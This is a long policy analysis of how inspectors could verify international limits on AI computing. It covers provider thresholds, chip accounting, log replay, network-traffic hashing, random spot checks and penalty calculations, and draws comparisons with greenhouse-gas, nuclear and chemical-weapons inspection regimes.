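All these proposals were written mainly with training in mind, and several of their assumptions fail for inference. A small cluster would need years to reach a training ceiling, but at the rate of ten copies per chip used earlier, 16 H100s could run 160 copies of a capable model from the first day. Slow connections between groups of chips would not prevent this, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends them because they obstruct training while letting text inference continue.

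Scher and colleagues acknowledge that controls on inference would have to be more invasive. They thought training limits would be enough because, in August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem capable of contributing much to developing superintelligence. Models have improved a great deal since then, so this is now a weaker reason not to control inference.

### Reading a threshold from the coverage curve

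A coverage curve plots the share of total capacity that inspectors cover against the number of providers they monitor, starting with the largest. The curve rises steeply at first and then flattens. Each added provider raises coverage by its own share of total capacity. If the world has 20 million H100-equivalents, adding a provider with 50,000 raises coverage by 0.25 percentage points, while adding one with 1,000 raises it by 0.005.

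Designers should base the threshold on the tolerable coordinated residual, such as the 3,200 chips calculated earlier, and exempt only providers smaller than that. Inspectors gain little for their effort beyond the point where the curve flattens, but the position of that point depends on how concentrated the industry is, not on how much capacity is dangerous. Once the threshold is set, the curve shows how many providers it brings in and how much capacity remains below it. If there are too many providers to inspect, negotiators can pay for more inspectors or accept a weaker agreement.

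Under the US greenhouse gas reporting programme, for example, facilities in most covered industries must report if they emit at least 25,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also considered other kinds of threshold, including capacity limits such as 25 megawatts. It estimated that a 25,000-tonne threshold would cover about 10,000 facilities and 85% of national emissions, and that a 10,000-tonne threshold would place a heavier burden on small businesses.

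The results were close to the estimate. For 2023, EPA received reports from over 8,000 facilities and suppliers, covering 85–90% of emissions. In an earlier EPA breakdown, about 7,600 emitting facilities accounted for only half of the national total. Most of the remaining coverage came from about 1,000 suppliers, which report the gases that products such as fuel would release when burned. Motorists don't have to report the petrol they burn because the fuel supplier has already reported it.

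Cloud companies could likewise report chips on behalf of thousands of tenants, and chip sellers could report sales to hosts too small to make a declaration. These reports would be less informative than similar reports for fuel, because a litre of petrol releases the same amount of carbon dioxide whoever burns it, while the risk from a chip depends on what it runs.

The greenhouse gas reporting programme exempts most small businesses, but it has still drawn complaints about its cost and may not survive. In September 2025 EPA proposed to end it, saying that this would save businesses up to $2.4 billion (EPA, 2025). Under the proposal, 46 source categories would stop reporting after the 2024 figures (EPA, 2026). In February 2026 the agency moved the deadline for 2025 reports from 31 March to 30 October and left the rest of the proposal for later (*Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse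 Gas Reporting Rule for 2025*, 2026). EPA said it would finalise the repeal by October (Chemnick, *EPA delays greenhouse gas reporting requirement*, 2026). In August the programme's future was still in dispute, and the oil and gas industry, which relies on the federal system, was trying to save it while weakening methane reporting (Santarsiero, *Inside the Struggle to Dismantle America’s Greenhouse Gas Data*, 2026).

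### Moving the boundaries in an illustrative population

Consider an invented world with 20 million H100-equivalents, similar to the number of chips in Epoch's count. It has the following providers.

| Tier | Size of provider (H100-equivalents) | Number of providers | Total capacity | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | Above 50,000 | 40 | 18.4 million | 92% |
| Middle | 1,000 to 50,000 | 600 | 1.2 million | 6% |
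| Lower | Below 1,000 | Many thousands | 0.4 million | 2% |

Upper-tier providers average 460,000 H100-equivalents and middle-tier providers average 2,000, so most middle-tier providers are close to their tier's lower boundary.

To see the effect of moving a boundary, suppose that ten of the 600 hosts have more than 20,000 H100-equivalents each and 300,000 in total, and that 1,000 of the small operators have between 100 and 1,000 each and 250,000 in total. Suppose also that fully accounting for one provider takes as much work as checking 50 middle-tier hosts. The table measures workload in units of the work needed to check one middle-tier host.

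| | Original boundaries | Upper boundary lowered to 20,000 | Lower boundary lowered to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Providers in the upper tier | 40 | 50 | 40 |
| Share of capacity fully accounted for | 92% | 93.5% | 92% |
| Hosts in the middle tier | 600 | 590 | 1,600 |
| Share declared and spot-checked | 6% | 4.5% | 7.25% |
| Lower-tier capacity | 400,000 | 400,000 | 150,000 |
| Workload | 2,600 | 3,090 | 3,600 |

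Lowering the upper boundary increases the workload by 19% and does not change the lower tier. It may still be worthwhile, because a host with 30,000 chips could complete a training run of 10²⁵ operations in about ten days, possibly between two spot checks. The upper boundary should therefore depend on how quickly inspectors would detect a breach in the middle tier. A boundary of 50,000 chips would suit an agreement that prohibits runs above 10²⁶ operations if inspectors could detect one within 58 days. They would need to do so in less than six days if the limit were 10²⁵.

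Lowering the other boundary increases the workload by 38% and raises coverage by only 1.25 percentage points, but it removes more than 60% of the lower-tier capacity. The largest exempt operator could run about 1,000 copies of a model instead of 10,000. A government able to commandeer a tenth of the lower tier would get 15,000 chips instead of 40,000. It could still use those 15,000 chips to complete a run of 10²⁵ operations in under three weeks, so a strict agreement could not rely on lowering this boundary alone.

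### How low the thresholds should be

Scher and colleagues argue that a threshold of 16 H100-equivalents would affect few people. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and individuals rarely own that many. A small organisation above the threshold might have to move its chips to a larger data centre, but it could keep using them remotely, as cloud customers already do. The draft allows the threshold to be lowered to eight. One reason for caution is that better training methods have cut the computing needed to reach a given capability about threefold a year.

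Governments may also be willing to accept inefficiency in order to cheat. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of a training run that needs 100,000 H100s, split between 20 data centres with 5,000 each. Even if this cost 30% more, a state could afford it. Inference would be even easier to split up.

Higher thresholds make monitoring cheaper and less intrusive. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and that 10,000 to 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts, enough for about 100. Many of these sites contain no AI chips, but inspectors would have to establish that. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* adds that monitoring could infringe privacy if it extended to consumer hardware, and could create security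 risks at military data centres. It argues that the danger from AI would probably outweigh these risks in most cases. That is harder to accept for inference, because most of the extra hosts covered by a lower threshold would be running ordinary services, and inspectors might see their customers' data.

A low threshold may also be unenforceable. Scher and colleagues expect data centres with 100,000 chips to be easy to find and those with 10,000 relatively easy. They are unsure about 1,000, and think sites with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. Koopmanschap and Barten agree that detecting hidden sites becomes impractical as the threshold falls, and say satellites can reliably detect sites only down to around 10,000 chips. They are more optimistic about chips already known to inspectors, which can be monitored at any scale, and about new chips, which can be tracked from the few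 factories that make them.

The enforceability objection therefore applies mainly to chips sold before tracking begins. These typically have a working life of only a few years, so a regime could start with high thresholds and lower them as tracked chips replace the old stock. Scher and colleagues consider a much faster schedule, under which sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents must be declared within ten days and those with more than 10,000 within the next 30 days. They warn that any delay gives states more time to hide chips and set up secret data centres. Registering all chip sales from the first day, including sales to operators still exempt from inspection, would at least keep newly sold chips out of the untracked stock.

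## Accounting fully for the largest providers

A provider in the upper tier has to show how many chips it has and what all of them do. Inspectors need both, because even a perfect record of what 460,000 chips ran doesn't cover another 20,000 that the provider never listed. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026), who writes for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues that nearly every proposal to slow AI development depends on both checks, since a company could use chips that nobody effectively monitors to break almost any rule. Lifland wants AI companies to disclose regularly how they divide their computing between uses such as AI research, safety research and serving customers. Outside auditors would verify the division and look for hidden capacity.

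A week later, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) turned the idea into a procedure for companies that report to the public and to domestic regulators. Inspectors working for a rival government would need to do more, because they could not simply trust a company's logs. They would count the chips, collect logs of the work, and compare the two. They would then record the data entering and leaving each site, rerun a random sample of the logged computations, and report whatever they could not explain.

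### Counting chips and logging work

Chip makers and sellers know what they shipped and to whom, so inspectors can add up the deliveries to a provider, subtract the chips it has resold or scrapped, and compare the result with what they find in its data centres. Suppose the provider should have 470,000 H100-equivalents according to the records, but inspectors find 460,000. The provider must then account for the other 10,000. If it resold them, the buyer's inventory should have grown by the same amount, and if it scrapped them, inspectors need to see the remains. Chips sold before tracking began can't be traced this way, so the first inventory at each provider will be the least reliable.

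Dean and Larsen propose keeping the logs in a database that covers all of a company's computing, measured in GPU-hours (hours of one AI chip's time). Every entry would show who ran the job, on what type of chip and when. Entries for customer inference would also give the model, the number of tokens and whether the outputs are used in training. They would include a transcript unless the company has promised the customer not to keep one. Entries for research would identify the code and datasets, and list any jobs or AI agents that the job started. An auditor could then trace an experiment back to the agent that launched it.

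Large hosts already keep part of this record. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that all four vendors it reviewed produce a usage record for each inference request at production scale, including counts of input and output tokens. It concludes that a regulator who required such records could expect technical compliance soon. But these records exist largely for billing, so they may leave out a company's own research, which it does not need to bill for. For servers that a cloud company rents out whole, the customer would have to supply the rest of the record.

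### Comparing capacity with reported work

Inspectors next check whether the logged work fills the available time. The average upper-tier provider in the illustrative population has 460,000 H100-equivalents, and its account for one month might look like this.

| | Chip-days |
|---|---|
| Capacity (460,000 H100-equivalents for 30 days) | 13,800,000 |
| Logged inference for customers | 8,000,000 |
| Logged research and training | 4,700,000 |
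| Idle, broken or awaiting installation | 1,000,000 |
| Unexplained | 100,000 |

The unexplained part is only 0.7% of capacity, but it equals about 3,300 chips running all month, enough for three training runs of 10²⁴ operations each.

Idle computing capacity needs as much checking as capacity in use. In Dean and Larsen's example of a disclosure, 7% of a company's computing is idle, which includes spare machines, downtime and new racks not yet in use. Across the illustrative upper tier, 7% would be 1.3 million H100-equivalents, three times the capacity of the whole lower tier. A power meter can help confirm that chips are off. But at roughly one kilowatt per H100-equivalent, a meter with a 1% error at this provider could miss 4,600 H100-equivalents.

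It is also hard to know how much work a busy chip has done. At the 500 tokens a second per H100 assumed earlier, 1,000 H100s serving a large model would produce 43 billion tokens in a day. If the logs list only 30 billion, the chips may have been idle for part of the day, or the logs may be incomplete. Inspectors can't tell which from the totals alone, because speed varies with the model, the length of the conversations and the number of users served together. They could narrow the range of expected output by running benchmarks on the provider's own machines, but probably not to a fraction of a percent.

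### Recording network traffic

The provider writes its own logs, so inspectors need some evidence that the provider cannot rewrite later. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device designed to provide this. The device sits on the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world and computes a hash of everything that passes. A hash is a short string of digits that serves as a fingerprint of the data, because changing even one bit produces a different hash.

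The inspectors receive only the hashes, and the provider stores the data. Later the inspectors choose some hashes at random, and the provider has to produce the matching data, which it cannot do if it has altered or deleted them. The matching takes place in a secure facility, so the inspectors never hold a customer's prompt or a model's parameters.

Passive optical splitters, which divide the light in a fibre without processing it, give the provider and the inspectors each a copy of the signals, so neither side has to trust a chip that the other supplied. The provider can check that only hashes go to the inspectors, and the inspectors can check that the provider has not tampered with the hashes.

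The provider would have to store a lot of data. Cankaya and colleagues consider a cluster of 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, and allow about 200 bytes for each token and its packaging. At those rates, the outputs alone come to about 7 petabytes (7 million gigabytes) a day. They still expect storage to be a negligible part of a data centre's cost.

Recording at the boundary makes it hard to get the results of undeclared work out of the building. It does not directly reveal work whose results stay inside, so inspectors still need to reconcile chip-hours. The design also assumes that data can leave only through the recorded cables, which guards, cameras and wiring inspections have to ensure.

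### Replaying a random sample

Replay means rerunning a reported computation to see whether it gives the reported output. Rerunning everything would require a second set of data centres, so inspectors choose computations at random after the provider has committed to its records.

Suppose inspectors rerun one computation in every 1,000. A provider that falsifies records can then expect to log about 1,000 false ones before inspectors catch the first. It has a 37% chance of getting 1,000 past them, a 5% chance of getting 3,000 past them and a 1% chance for 4,600.

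How much this matters depends on the size of each computation. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) uses data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. The average request in that data has about 5,400 tokens of prompt and 600 of response. With a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, and the inference speed assumed earlier, such a request takes about 12 seconds on one H100. A thousand false log entries for requests of this size would conceal only a little over three hours of one chip's time. But if a single entry could cover 1,000 chips for a day, 1,000 false entries would conceal a million chip-days, enough for more than three training runs of 10²⁵ operations.

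The agreement therefore has to cap the size of each computation. If inspectors rerun one in 1,000 computations, each must be smaller than about ten chip-days to give them a 95% chance of catching a provider before its false records add up to a training run of 10²⁴ operations (29,000 chip-days). A provider would have to log a longer job as a series of short steps and save enough information at each step for inspectors to rerun that step separately.

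Inspectors could instead rerun a fixed number of computations, however many the provider performs. If a share p of the records is false and inspectors rerun k of them, the chance of catching at least one false record is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Cankaya calculates that this chance is 96% with 3,200 reruns and 0.1% of records false. Finding a share ten times smaller with the same confidence takes ten times as many reruns. Either number of reruns takes little compute. Rerunning 3,200 average requests takes about 3.8 × 10¹⁸ operations, or 11 hours on one H100 at the speed assumed here.

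If inspectors checked a sample of 3,200 requests every day at a provider with 460,000 H100-equivalents, and all requests were of similar size, the provider could expect to falsify only about 144 chip-days of work in total (460,000 divided by 3,200) before inspectors caught a false record. Requests vary in size, so inspectors should sample them in proportion to the computing they use. Otherwise, inspectors could miss a few very large false records among millions of small true ones.

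Replay can thus make the declared records very reliable, using a small fraction of the computation the original work took. It cannot show that a chip did nothing besides the declared work, or that the declared work was allowed. The larger errors will probably come from counting chips, measuring idle time and classifying jobs.

### Making computations repeatable

Replay works best if an honest rerun gives exactly the same result, but AI chips do not always seem to produce one. They round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends on the type of chip, the software and the number of requests the chip processes together (the batch size). If inspectors have to tolerate small differences, a dishonest provider can blame rounding for a mismatch. The tolerated differences also leave some room to hide information in the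 outputs.

Cankaya, a researcher at MIRI, found that most of this apparent randomness is avoidable. Standard inference software gave identical results, bit for bit, when the conditions were the same. The exception was software for some compressed models, which adds partial results in whatever order they happen to arrive. To make other outputs repeatable, a provider has to record:

- the type of chip
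- the exact parameters of the model, in the format it used
- how it divided the model among chips
- the versions of its software
- the batch size at each step.

Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, and recording it takes one whole number per step, a negligible burden.

A provider could also use software whose results do not depend on the batch size. Cankaya cites a 2025 version from Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, that reduced output by about 20%. Across the illustrative upper tier, that would equal the loss of 3.7 million H100-equivalents. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has since reported minimal overhead for similar software in its V4 model. But with such software, inspectors could no longer use the batch size's effect on results to check whether the provider reported the true number of requests, and so how fully it was using the chip.

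### Secrecy and trust in the replay machine

To rerun a computation, a machine needs the model's parameters and the customer's prompt. The provider must be confident that the machine won't leak any data, and the inspectors must be confident that its results haven't been falsified. Whichever side supplies the machine, the other has reason to distrust it.

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working draft by Cankaya, suggests replaying computations inside the monitored facility, on machines with no outside connection. Confidential data would never leave the facility, even in encrypted form. Several machines from different supply chains would perform the same computation and compare results, and inspectors would receive only an answer in a format agreed beforehand. Each side would distrust any chip that its own country did not make and assemble, even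 after inspecting it.

Simulating the provider's chips in software would help here, because inspectors could then use ordinary processors that they trust. Cankaya estimates that tens to hundreds of these processors would be enough for the sampling. Someone still has to watch continuously who enters the data centre and which devices they touch, and inspectors have to check components at random for tampering.

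The draft says the whole system should cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for an international agreement, give an estimate of 0.1–1% of the cost of each new data centre. These figures are untested because nobody has yet built a full system.

Cryptography might eventually remove the need for a trusted replay machine. A zero-knowledge proof lets a provider show that it performed a computation correctly without revealing the data. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues report that existing proof systems can take hundreds of seconds per query for models with billions of parameters. They propose a method that needs less computation, in which the provider commits to a record of the intermediate steps and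 reveals only a few entries, along randomly chosen paths from the output back to the input. This gives statistical evidence, rather than a full proof, that the provider ran the model it declared.

### What prototypes showed in 2026

The strongest experimental result is for replay. Cankaya wrote a program that runs on ordinary processors and predicts, bit for bit, the intermediate results that a model produces on several types of Nvidia chip. The test model was Qwen3-4B, which has 4 billion parameters. On a text of 4,000 tokens, the program matched all 71 million values that Cankaya compared in the hardest part of the calculation.

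That model is far smaller than the ones that would most interest inspectors. Most frontier models also use a different design, a mixture of experts, in which each token uses only some of the parameters. In Cankaya's tests on real chips, nearly all such models gave identical results when run twice, but the simulator does not yet handle them. Cankaya expects the method to extend to them and to other makers' chips. The experiments did not cover training, which uses more of the operations that can make results unrepeatable. Upper-tier providers do a great deal of training, so a method tested only for inference would leave much of their work unchecked.

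Traffic recording is at an earlier stage. Cankaya and colleagues have designed a system and simulated one part of it, and they say the whole system still needs testing on real equipment. Their simulation processed about 39 megabits a second, while a typical data-centre link carries 100 gigabits a second, about 2,500 times as much. Other engineers have built devices that clean up traffic at full speed, so the gap can probably be closed. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration in a few months.

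Another proposed check is to erase a machine's memory periodically and prove that nothing undeclared remains in it. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* reports first experiments with Nvidia's H200 chips. It estimates that the check would take about 24 hours on a newer GB200 system, because disks are slow to write, or 43 minutes if inspectors ignore the disks. A provider could hardly lose a day of work to every check, so inspectors would have to move the disks elsewhere or find another way to check them.

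These are separate components, and nobody has yet shown them working together at a large host that is trying to cheat. On 1 December 2026, David (in Somerville), a blogger who disclaims expertise, judged in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the tools are not ready to deploy. David thinks a treaty signed now to pause training would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites, until the technical tools allowed the data centres to reopen.

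### Reporting what nobody can explain

Even an honest provider will have gaps in its records. Cankaya and colleagues use figures from Meta's training of Llama 3, which imply about one unexpected hardware failure per 50,000 chip-hours. At that rate, a provider with 460,000 chips would have about 220 failures a day. Some replays will also fail because of faults in the chips or in the inspectors' own software. Before relying on the system, both sides need to measure how often replays fail when nobody is cheating. Treating every mismatch as a breach would soon make the agreement collapse, while inspectors who dismissed them all as faults would deter nobody from cheating.

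Nuclear inspectors call the equivalent remainder "material unaccounted for". They take the material a plant had at the start of a period, add what it received, subtract what it shipped, and compare the result with what they measure. A plant that started with 100 kg of plutonium, received 50 kg and shipped 40 kg should have 110 kg. If inspectors measure 108 kg, the other 2 kg is unaccounted for. It may be stuck in pipes, or the measurements may be slightly wrong, so inspectors check whether the difference is larger than ordinary error would explain.

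This test becomes weaker as plants get larger. The IAEA's benchmark for a plant that extracts plutonium from used fuel is an uncertainty of about 1%. For a plant that handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, 1% is 80 kg, ten times the agency's significant quantity. A plant can therefore meet the benchmark even though inspectors cannot rule out a diversion large enough for several weapons.

Chips are easier to count than plutonium, because they are separate objects with serial numbers and do not leave residue in pipes. Their use is harder to measure. Inspectors who doubt a plutonium figure can often measure the material again. But they can learn what a chip did on a past day only from records made at the time, so gaps in those records may be permanent.

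Dean and Larsen suggest that a company publish a report every two weeks showing how its computing is divided overall and describing the auditor's methods. The report would list the discrepancies the auditor could not resolve and give an estimated error rate. It would also describe perhaps 30 projects that the company says do not advance AI capabilities, chosen at random, with each project's chance of selection proportional to the computing it uses.

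Dean and Larsen argue that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would be under great pressure to get around it. They say that with additional measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6% even under that pressure. Part of the difficulty is deciding which research advances capabilities, and they concede that they have no crisp definition of such research. In the version on the AI Futures Project's blog, Larsen and Dean (2026) add that they published quickly and are not very confident in any given detail.

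An error of 6% may be good enough for their purpose of showing that a company has moved much of its computing away from capabilities research. In their example, the share going to such research falls from 64% to 19%, a change that a 6% error could not hide. An agreement meant to prevent secret projects needs much greater accuracy.

### How much an accounting error can hide

In the illustrative population, the upper tier consists of the 40 providers that inspectors examine most closely, which together have 18.4 million H100-equivalents. The lower tier consists of thousands of providers that inspectors never visit, which together have 400,000. An error of 1% across the upper tier is 184,000 H100-equivalents, and an error of 6% is 1.1 million. At 6%, inspectors could leave more capacity unchecked in the upper tier than in the whole lower tier.

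The same comparison applies to Plan A's claim, as reported by Rodriguez and Cox, that about 99% of AI computing is in large data centres that states could declare. In a world with 20 million H100-equivalents, the other 1% is 200,000. A 1% error in accounting for those large data centres would hide nearly as many.

| Accounting error | One average provider (460,000) | Half the upper tier (9.2 million) | Whole upper tier (18.4 million) |
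|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 27,600 | 552,000 | 1,104,000 |
| 1% | 4,600 | 92,000 | 184,000 |
| 0.2% | 920 | 18,400 | 36,800 |
| 0.1% | 460 | 9,200 | 18,400 |

The error has to be below about 0.17% to keep the hidden total across the tier below 32,000, the number that could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. If the agreement prohibits runs of 10²⁵ operations, the limit falls to about 0.02%.

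These figures assume that one actor could use the whole margin, which may be too pessimistic. Forty rival companies in several countries are unlikely to pool their hidden chips. If each company's account had an independent random error of 1%, the errors would partly cancel, and the typical error in the total would be about 29,000 chips instead of 184,000. But inspectors cannot count on this when a government might direct all the companies on its territory. A government with half the upper tier could hide 32,000 chips if the error exceeded 0.35%.

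Traffic recording would make some of the hidden capacity less useful, because a provider would struggle to get the results out of a monitored building. But the outputs of monitored inference might help with training on unmonitored chips. A given number of unmonitored chips could then achieve more than the table implies, and inspectors would need to be even more accurate.

A provider is therefore "fully accounted for" only to within some error, which the agreement has to state. Like the residual, this error is better stated in chips than as a percentage, with a confidence level. Negotiators might require inspectors to be 95% sure that no provider has more than 3,200 H100-equivalents in unexplained use, and set each country's total limit below the sum of its providers' limits. An error of 3,200 is 0.7% of the average provider's capacity here, and about 0.1% for a provider with 3 million H100-equivalents.

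## Checking mid-sized hosts by declaration and random inspection

The illustrative population includes 600 middle-tier hosts, with an average of 2,000 H100-equivalents each. Full accounting would be too expensive to repeat at all of them, so inspectors rely on declarations and random visits.

Inspectors have checked part of the chemical industry this way since 2000. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons, but thousands of ordinary factories have equipment that could make them. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the treaty's inspections, cannot watch all these factories. Member states therefore declare what the treaty calls "other chemical production facilities", and the OPCW visits a small random sample.

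### What a host should declare

The chemical declarations are short. The treaty's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, requires a state to list each plant's name, owner, address and main activities, its approximate number of production units, and its output as a broad range, such as 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes a year. A state must declare a plant that made more than 200 tonnes of ordinary organic chemicals in the previous year, or more than 30 tonnes of a chemical containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, which are ingredients of many chemical weapons. Plants making chemicals with these elements are open to routine inspection only above 200 tonnes, so those making between 30 and 200 tonnes are declared but not routinely inspected.

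An AI host's declaration would have to be more detailed than a factory's, because moving chips or changing what they run is far easier than moving a reactor. The table lists what the declaration should contain and who besides the host could confirm each item.

| Item | Who can confirm it | How a host might get round the check |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, by type and serial number | Chip makers, dealers and customs officers | Buying smuggled chips, or old ones sold before tracking began |
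| Sites, with their power supply | Electricity companies and landlords | Generating its own power |
| Beneficial owners (the people who ultimately control the host) | Company registries and banks | Using shell companies |
| Large tenants and the capacity they rent | The tenants, from their own invoices | Renting through an intermediary |
| Models served | Customers, for public services only | Running a different model for itself |
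| Network links inside and between sites | Telecoms companies, for links between sites | Adding cables inside the building |

Inspectors can check much of this remotely for all 600 hosts. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests looking in customs data for imports of AI chips that far exceed the needs of a region's declared sites. Banks could flag large purchases of AI hardware, and investigators could match these with the customs records. Electricity use gives a cruder check. At about one kilowatt per H100-equivalent, the average middle-tier host draws 2 megawatts. If its bills show 3 megawatts, it may have 1,000 undeclared chips or inefficient cooling. Wasil and colleagues warn that a host could also hide its consumption by placing a data centre inside a power plant.

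The list of models is the hardest item to confirm from outside. An inspector could pose as a customer, send prompts to a public service and compare the answers with those of the declared model. This test would not cover chips the host uses for its own work.

Chemical declarations are annual, which would be too infrequent for AI hosts. An average middle-tier host could complete a training run of 10²⁵ operations in 145 days, so a host could buy chips, use them for a prohibited run and sell them between two annual declarations. Quarterly declarations would be better, with immediate notice of any large purchase or sale. OPCW's *Initiative by the Director-General on a Methodology* (2011) warns that inaccurate declarations can send inspectors to irrelevant plants, and that late ones can keep a plant out of the random draw for inspection.

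### A spot check from notice to report

The OPCW must give a state at least 120 hours' notice before its inspectors reach one of these plants. The visit lasts no more than 24 hours unless both sides agree to extend it. Inspectors compare the plant with its declaration and look for the most dangerous chemicals on the treaty's lists. They may take samples, but they see records only if the state agrees that this would help. The state can also restrict access to protect trade secrets.

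Five days' notice of an inspection does less harm at a chemical plant, where traces may remain in the equipment, than it would at a data centre. A host could stop a prohibited workload and delete the model within minutes. In five days, it could also load the 125 servers that hold 1,000 chips onto lorries. AI hosts should therefore get only hours of notice, and inspectors need evidence that exists before the notice arrives.

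The IAEA faced a similar problem at plants that make reactor fuel, where material can arrive and leave between inspections. It introduced short-notice random inspections. The operator regularly files declarations in a secure "mailbox" and cannot change them afterwards. It keeps the declared material on site for an agreed time, so that inspectors who arrive unexpectedly can check it against the declarations. An AI host could send inspectors a daily hash of its usage logs, and they would check the logs against the hashes during a visit.

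An average host would have 2,000 chips in about 250 servers. The host's management software can list every serial number, but the host controls that software, so inspectors should also open some servers and read the numbers on the chips. If the host had misreported the contents of one server in ten, opening 27 at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one false entry. Other inspectors can walk through adjoining rooms, follow network cables and read the power meter. They can also hash the model parameters loaded on a few servers and compare the hashes with those of the declared models.

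Inspectors can interview employees at the same time. According to Baker and colleagues, inconsistencies between employees' answers may reveal a violation, depending on how well the employees lie. Wasil and colleagues add that meeting staff in person gives potential whistleblowers a way to speak even if their employer blocks other contact.

The visit ends with a written report. A UK government guide for chemical companies includes a template for the inspectors' preliminary findings, so a plant can see in advance what they will record. The report on an AI host should list the chips counted and every mismatch with the declaration, and set a deadline for the host to explain each one.

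In a day, inspectors can establish how many chips an average host has at that site, and probably which models are running. They will learn much less about what the chips were doing last month. The hashes prove that the host has not rewritten its logs since hashing them, but the logs may have been false from the beginning. Tenants who rent whole servers may also encrypt their work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* judges that workloads are difficult to classify from outside measurements such as power use when a state is trying to deceive the inspectors. Classification would be easier if the operator briefly let inspectors see the code, because they could then learn what measurements known workloads produce. Inspectors could also leave cameras to confirm that the chips stay where they are.

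Bigger hosts take longer to inspect. A host with 50,000 chips has more than 6,000 servers, and inspectors would have to open about 150 of them to have a 95% chance of noticing that 1,000 chips were not as declared.

Nobody has measured how often such visits would detect a breach. The calculations below assume 80%, which may be optimistic if the host knows what inspectors look for.

### How many visits are enough

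Suppose inspectors visit 60 of the 600 hosts each year, chosen with equal probability. If one host is violating the agreement, inspectors have a 10% chance of visiting it. If ten are, the chance of missing all ten is about 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, so they have a 65% chance of visiting at least one.

In general, if inspectors visit a fraction f of the hosts and d hosts are violating, the chance of visiting at least one violator is about

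1 − (1 − f)^d.

If a visit detects a breach with probability s, the chance of catching a single violator falls from f to f × s. With s at 80%, that chance falls to 8%, and the chance of catching at least one of ten violators falls to 57%.

| Hosts visited each year | Chance of visiting a single violator | Chance of visiting at least one of ten | Chance of catching a single violator | Chance of catching at least one of ten |
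|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10% | 65% | 8% | 57% |
| 155 | 26% | 95% | 21% | 90% |
| 300 | 50% | 99.9% | 40% | 99.4% |

Inspectors would need to make about 155 visits a year to have a 95% chance of visiting at least one of ten violators, and about 194 to have a 95% chance of catching at least one. If there were only one violator, visiting every host once would give inspectors only an 80% chance of catching it.

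These figures assume that a visit at any time in the year would reveal the breach. If the evidence disappears when the workload stops, inspectors can detect a 30-day breach only during those 30 days, when they make about five visits. Their chance of visiting the violator in time falls from 10% to less than 1%, and raising it back to 10% would take 730 visits a year. Reliable logs that preserve the evidence could therefore be worth more than several hundred extra inspections.

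A host that inspectors visit in January has to stay in the draw, or it will know that it won't be inspected again that year. If inspectors draw five of the 600 hosts each month, keeping visited hosts in the draw lowers a given host's chance of at least one visit in the year only slightly, from 10% to 9.6%.

### How large a penalty would deter cheating

Inspection games, a branch of game theory that grew out of research on arms control, model an operator deciding whether to cheat and an inspector deciding where to look. If the inspector follows a predictable schedule, the operator cheats between visits, so random inspections work better.

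In the simplest version, an operator that cheats successfully gains G. With probability p, inspectors catch it, in which case it loses the gain and pays a penalty F. Its expected profit from cheating is (1 − p)G − pF. A rational operator will comply if this is negative, which means that

F / G > (1 − p) / p.

For a single violator in the illustrative population, p is 0.08, so the penalty must be more than 11.5 times the gain. If cheating would earn the operator $10 million, the penalty must exceed $115 million. For a scheme spread over ten hosts, p is 0.57, so the penalty must exceed only about three-quarters of the gain, or $7.5 million for the same $10 million gain.

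The lower figure applies only if the penalty falls on whoever directs the whole scheme. If ten operators cheat independently, each still faces an 8% chance of being caught. A company that secretly rents from or owns ten hosts may escape the penalty if inspectors punish only the host they visited. The declaration therefore has to identify large tenants and beneficial owners.

The condition also assumes that a violator loses its gain when inspectors catch it, but a violator running inference may keep the work already done. If violators always keep their gain, the penalty F must exceed G/p, which is 12.5 times the gain for a single host and about 1.75 times for the scheme with ten.

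Penalties are also limited by what a host can pay. A host worth $50 million cannot pay $115 million, and its owners may prefer to let it go bankrupt. An agreement could add other penalties, such as a ban on buying chips or prison for managers who sign false declarations. If the largest credible penalty is four times the gain, p, the chance of catching a breach, has to be more than 20%. If each visit detects 80% of breaches, inspectors would have to visit a quarter of the hosts each year, or 150.

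Operators also respond to the risk they perceive. Some will overestimate it, while others will assume that inspectors never come. Every operator can also read the inspectorate's budget. If cuts reduced the number of visits from 60 to 40, the penalty needed for a single host would rise from 11.5 to almost 18 times the gain.

The model fits companies better than governments. No court can fine a major power, so the main penalty would be that its rivals stop complying with the agreement. A government that expected its secret project to give it a decisive lead might accept that risk, and might also protect a host that was cheating on its behalf.

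### How the chemical weapons inspectors choose plants

The OPCW has had to work with far fewer visits per site than the illustrative regime. For 2015, it planned 169 inspections among 4,278 eligible plants, according to *Data Analytics and the CWC* (Gulay and Forman, 2015). That is about 4% a year, or an average of one visit to each plant every 25 years.

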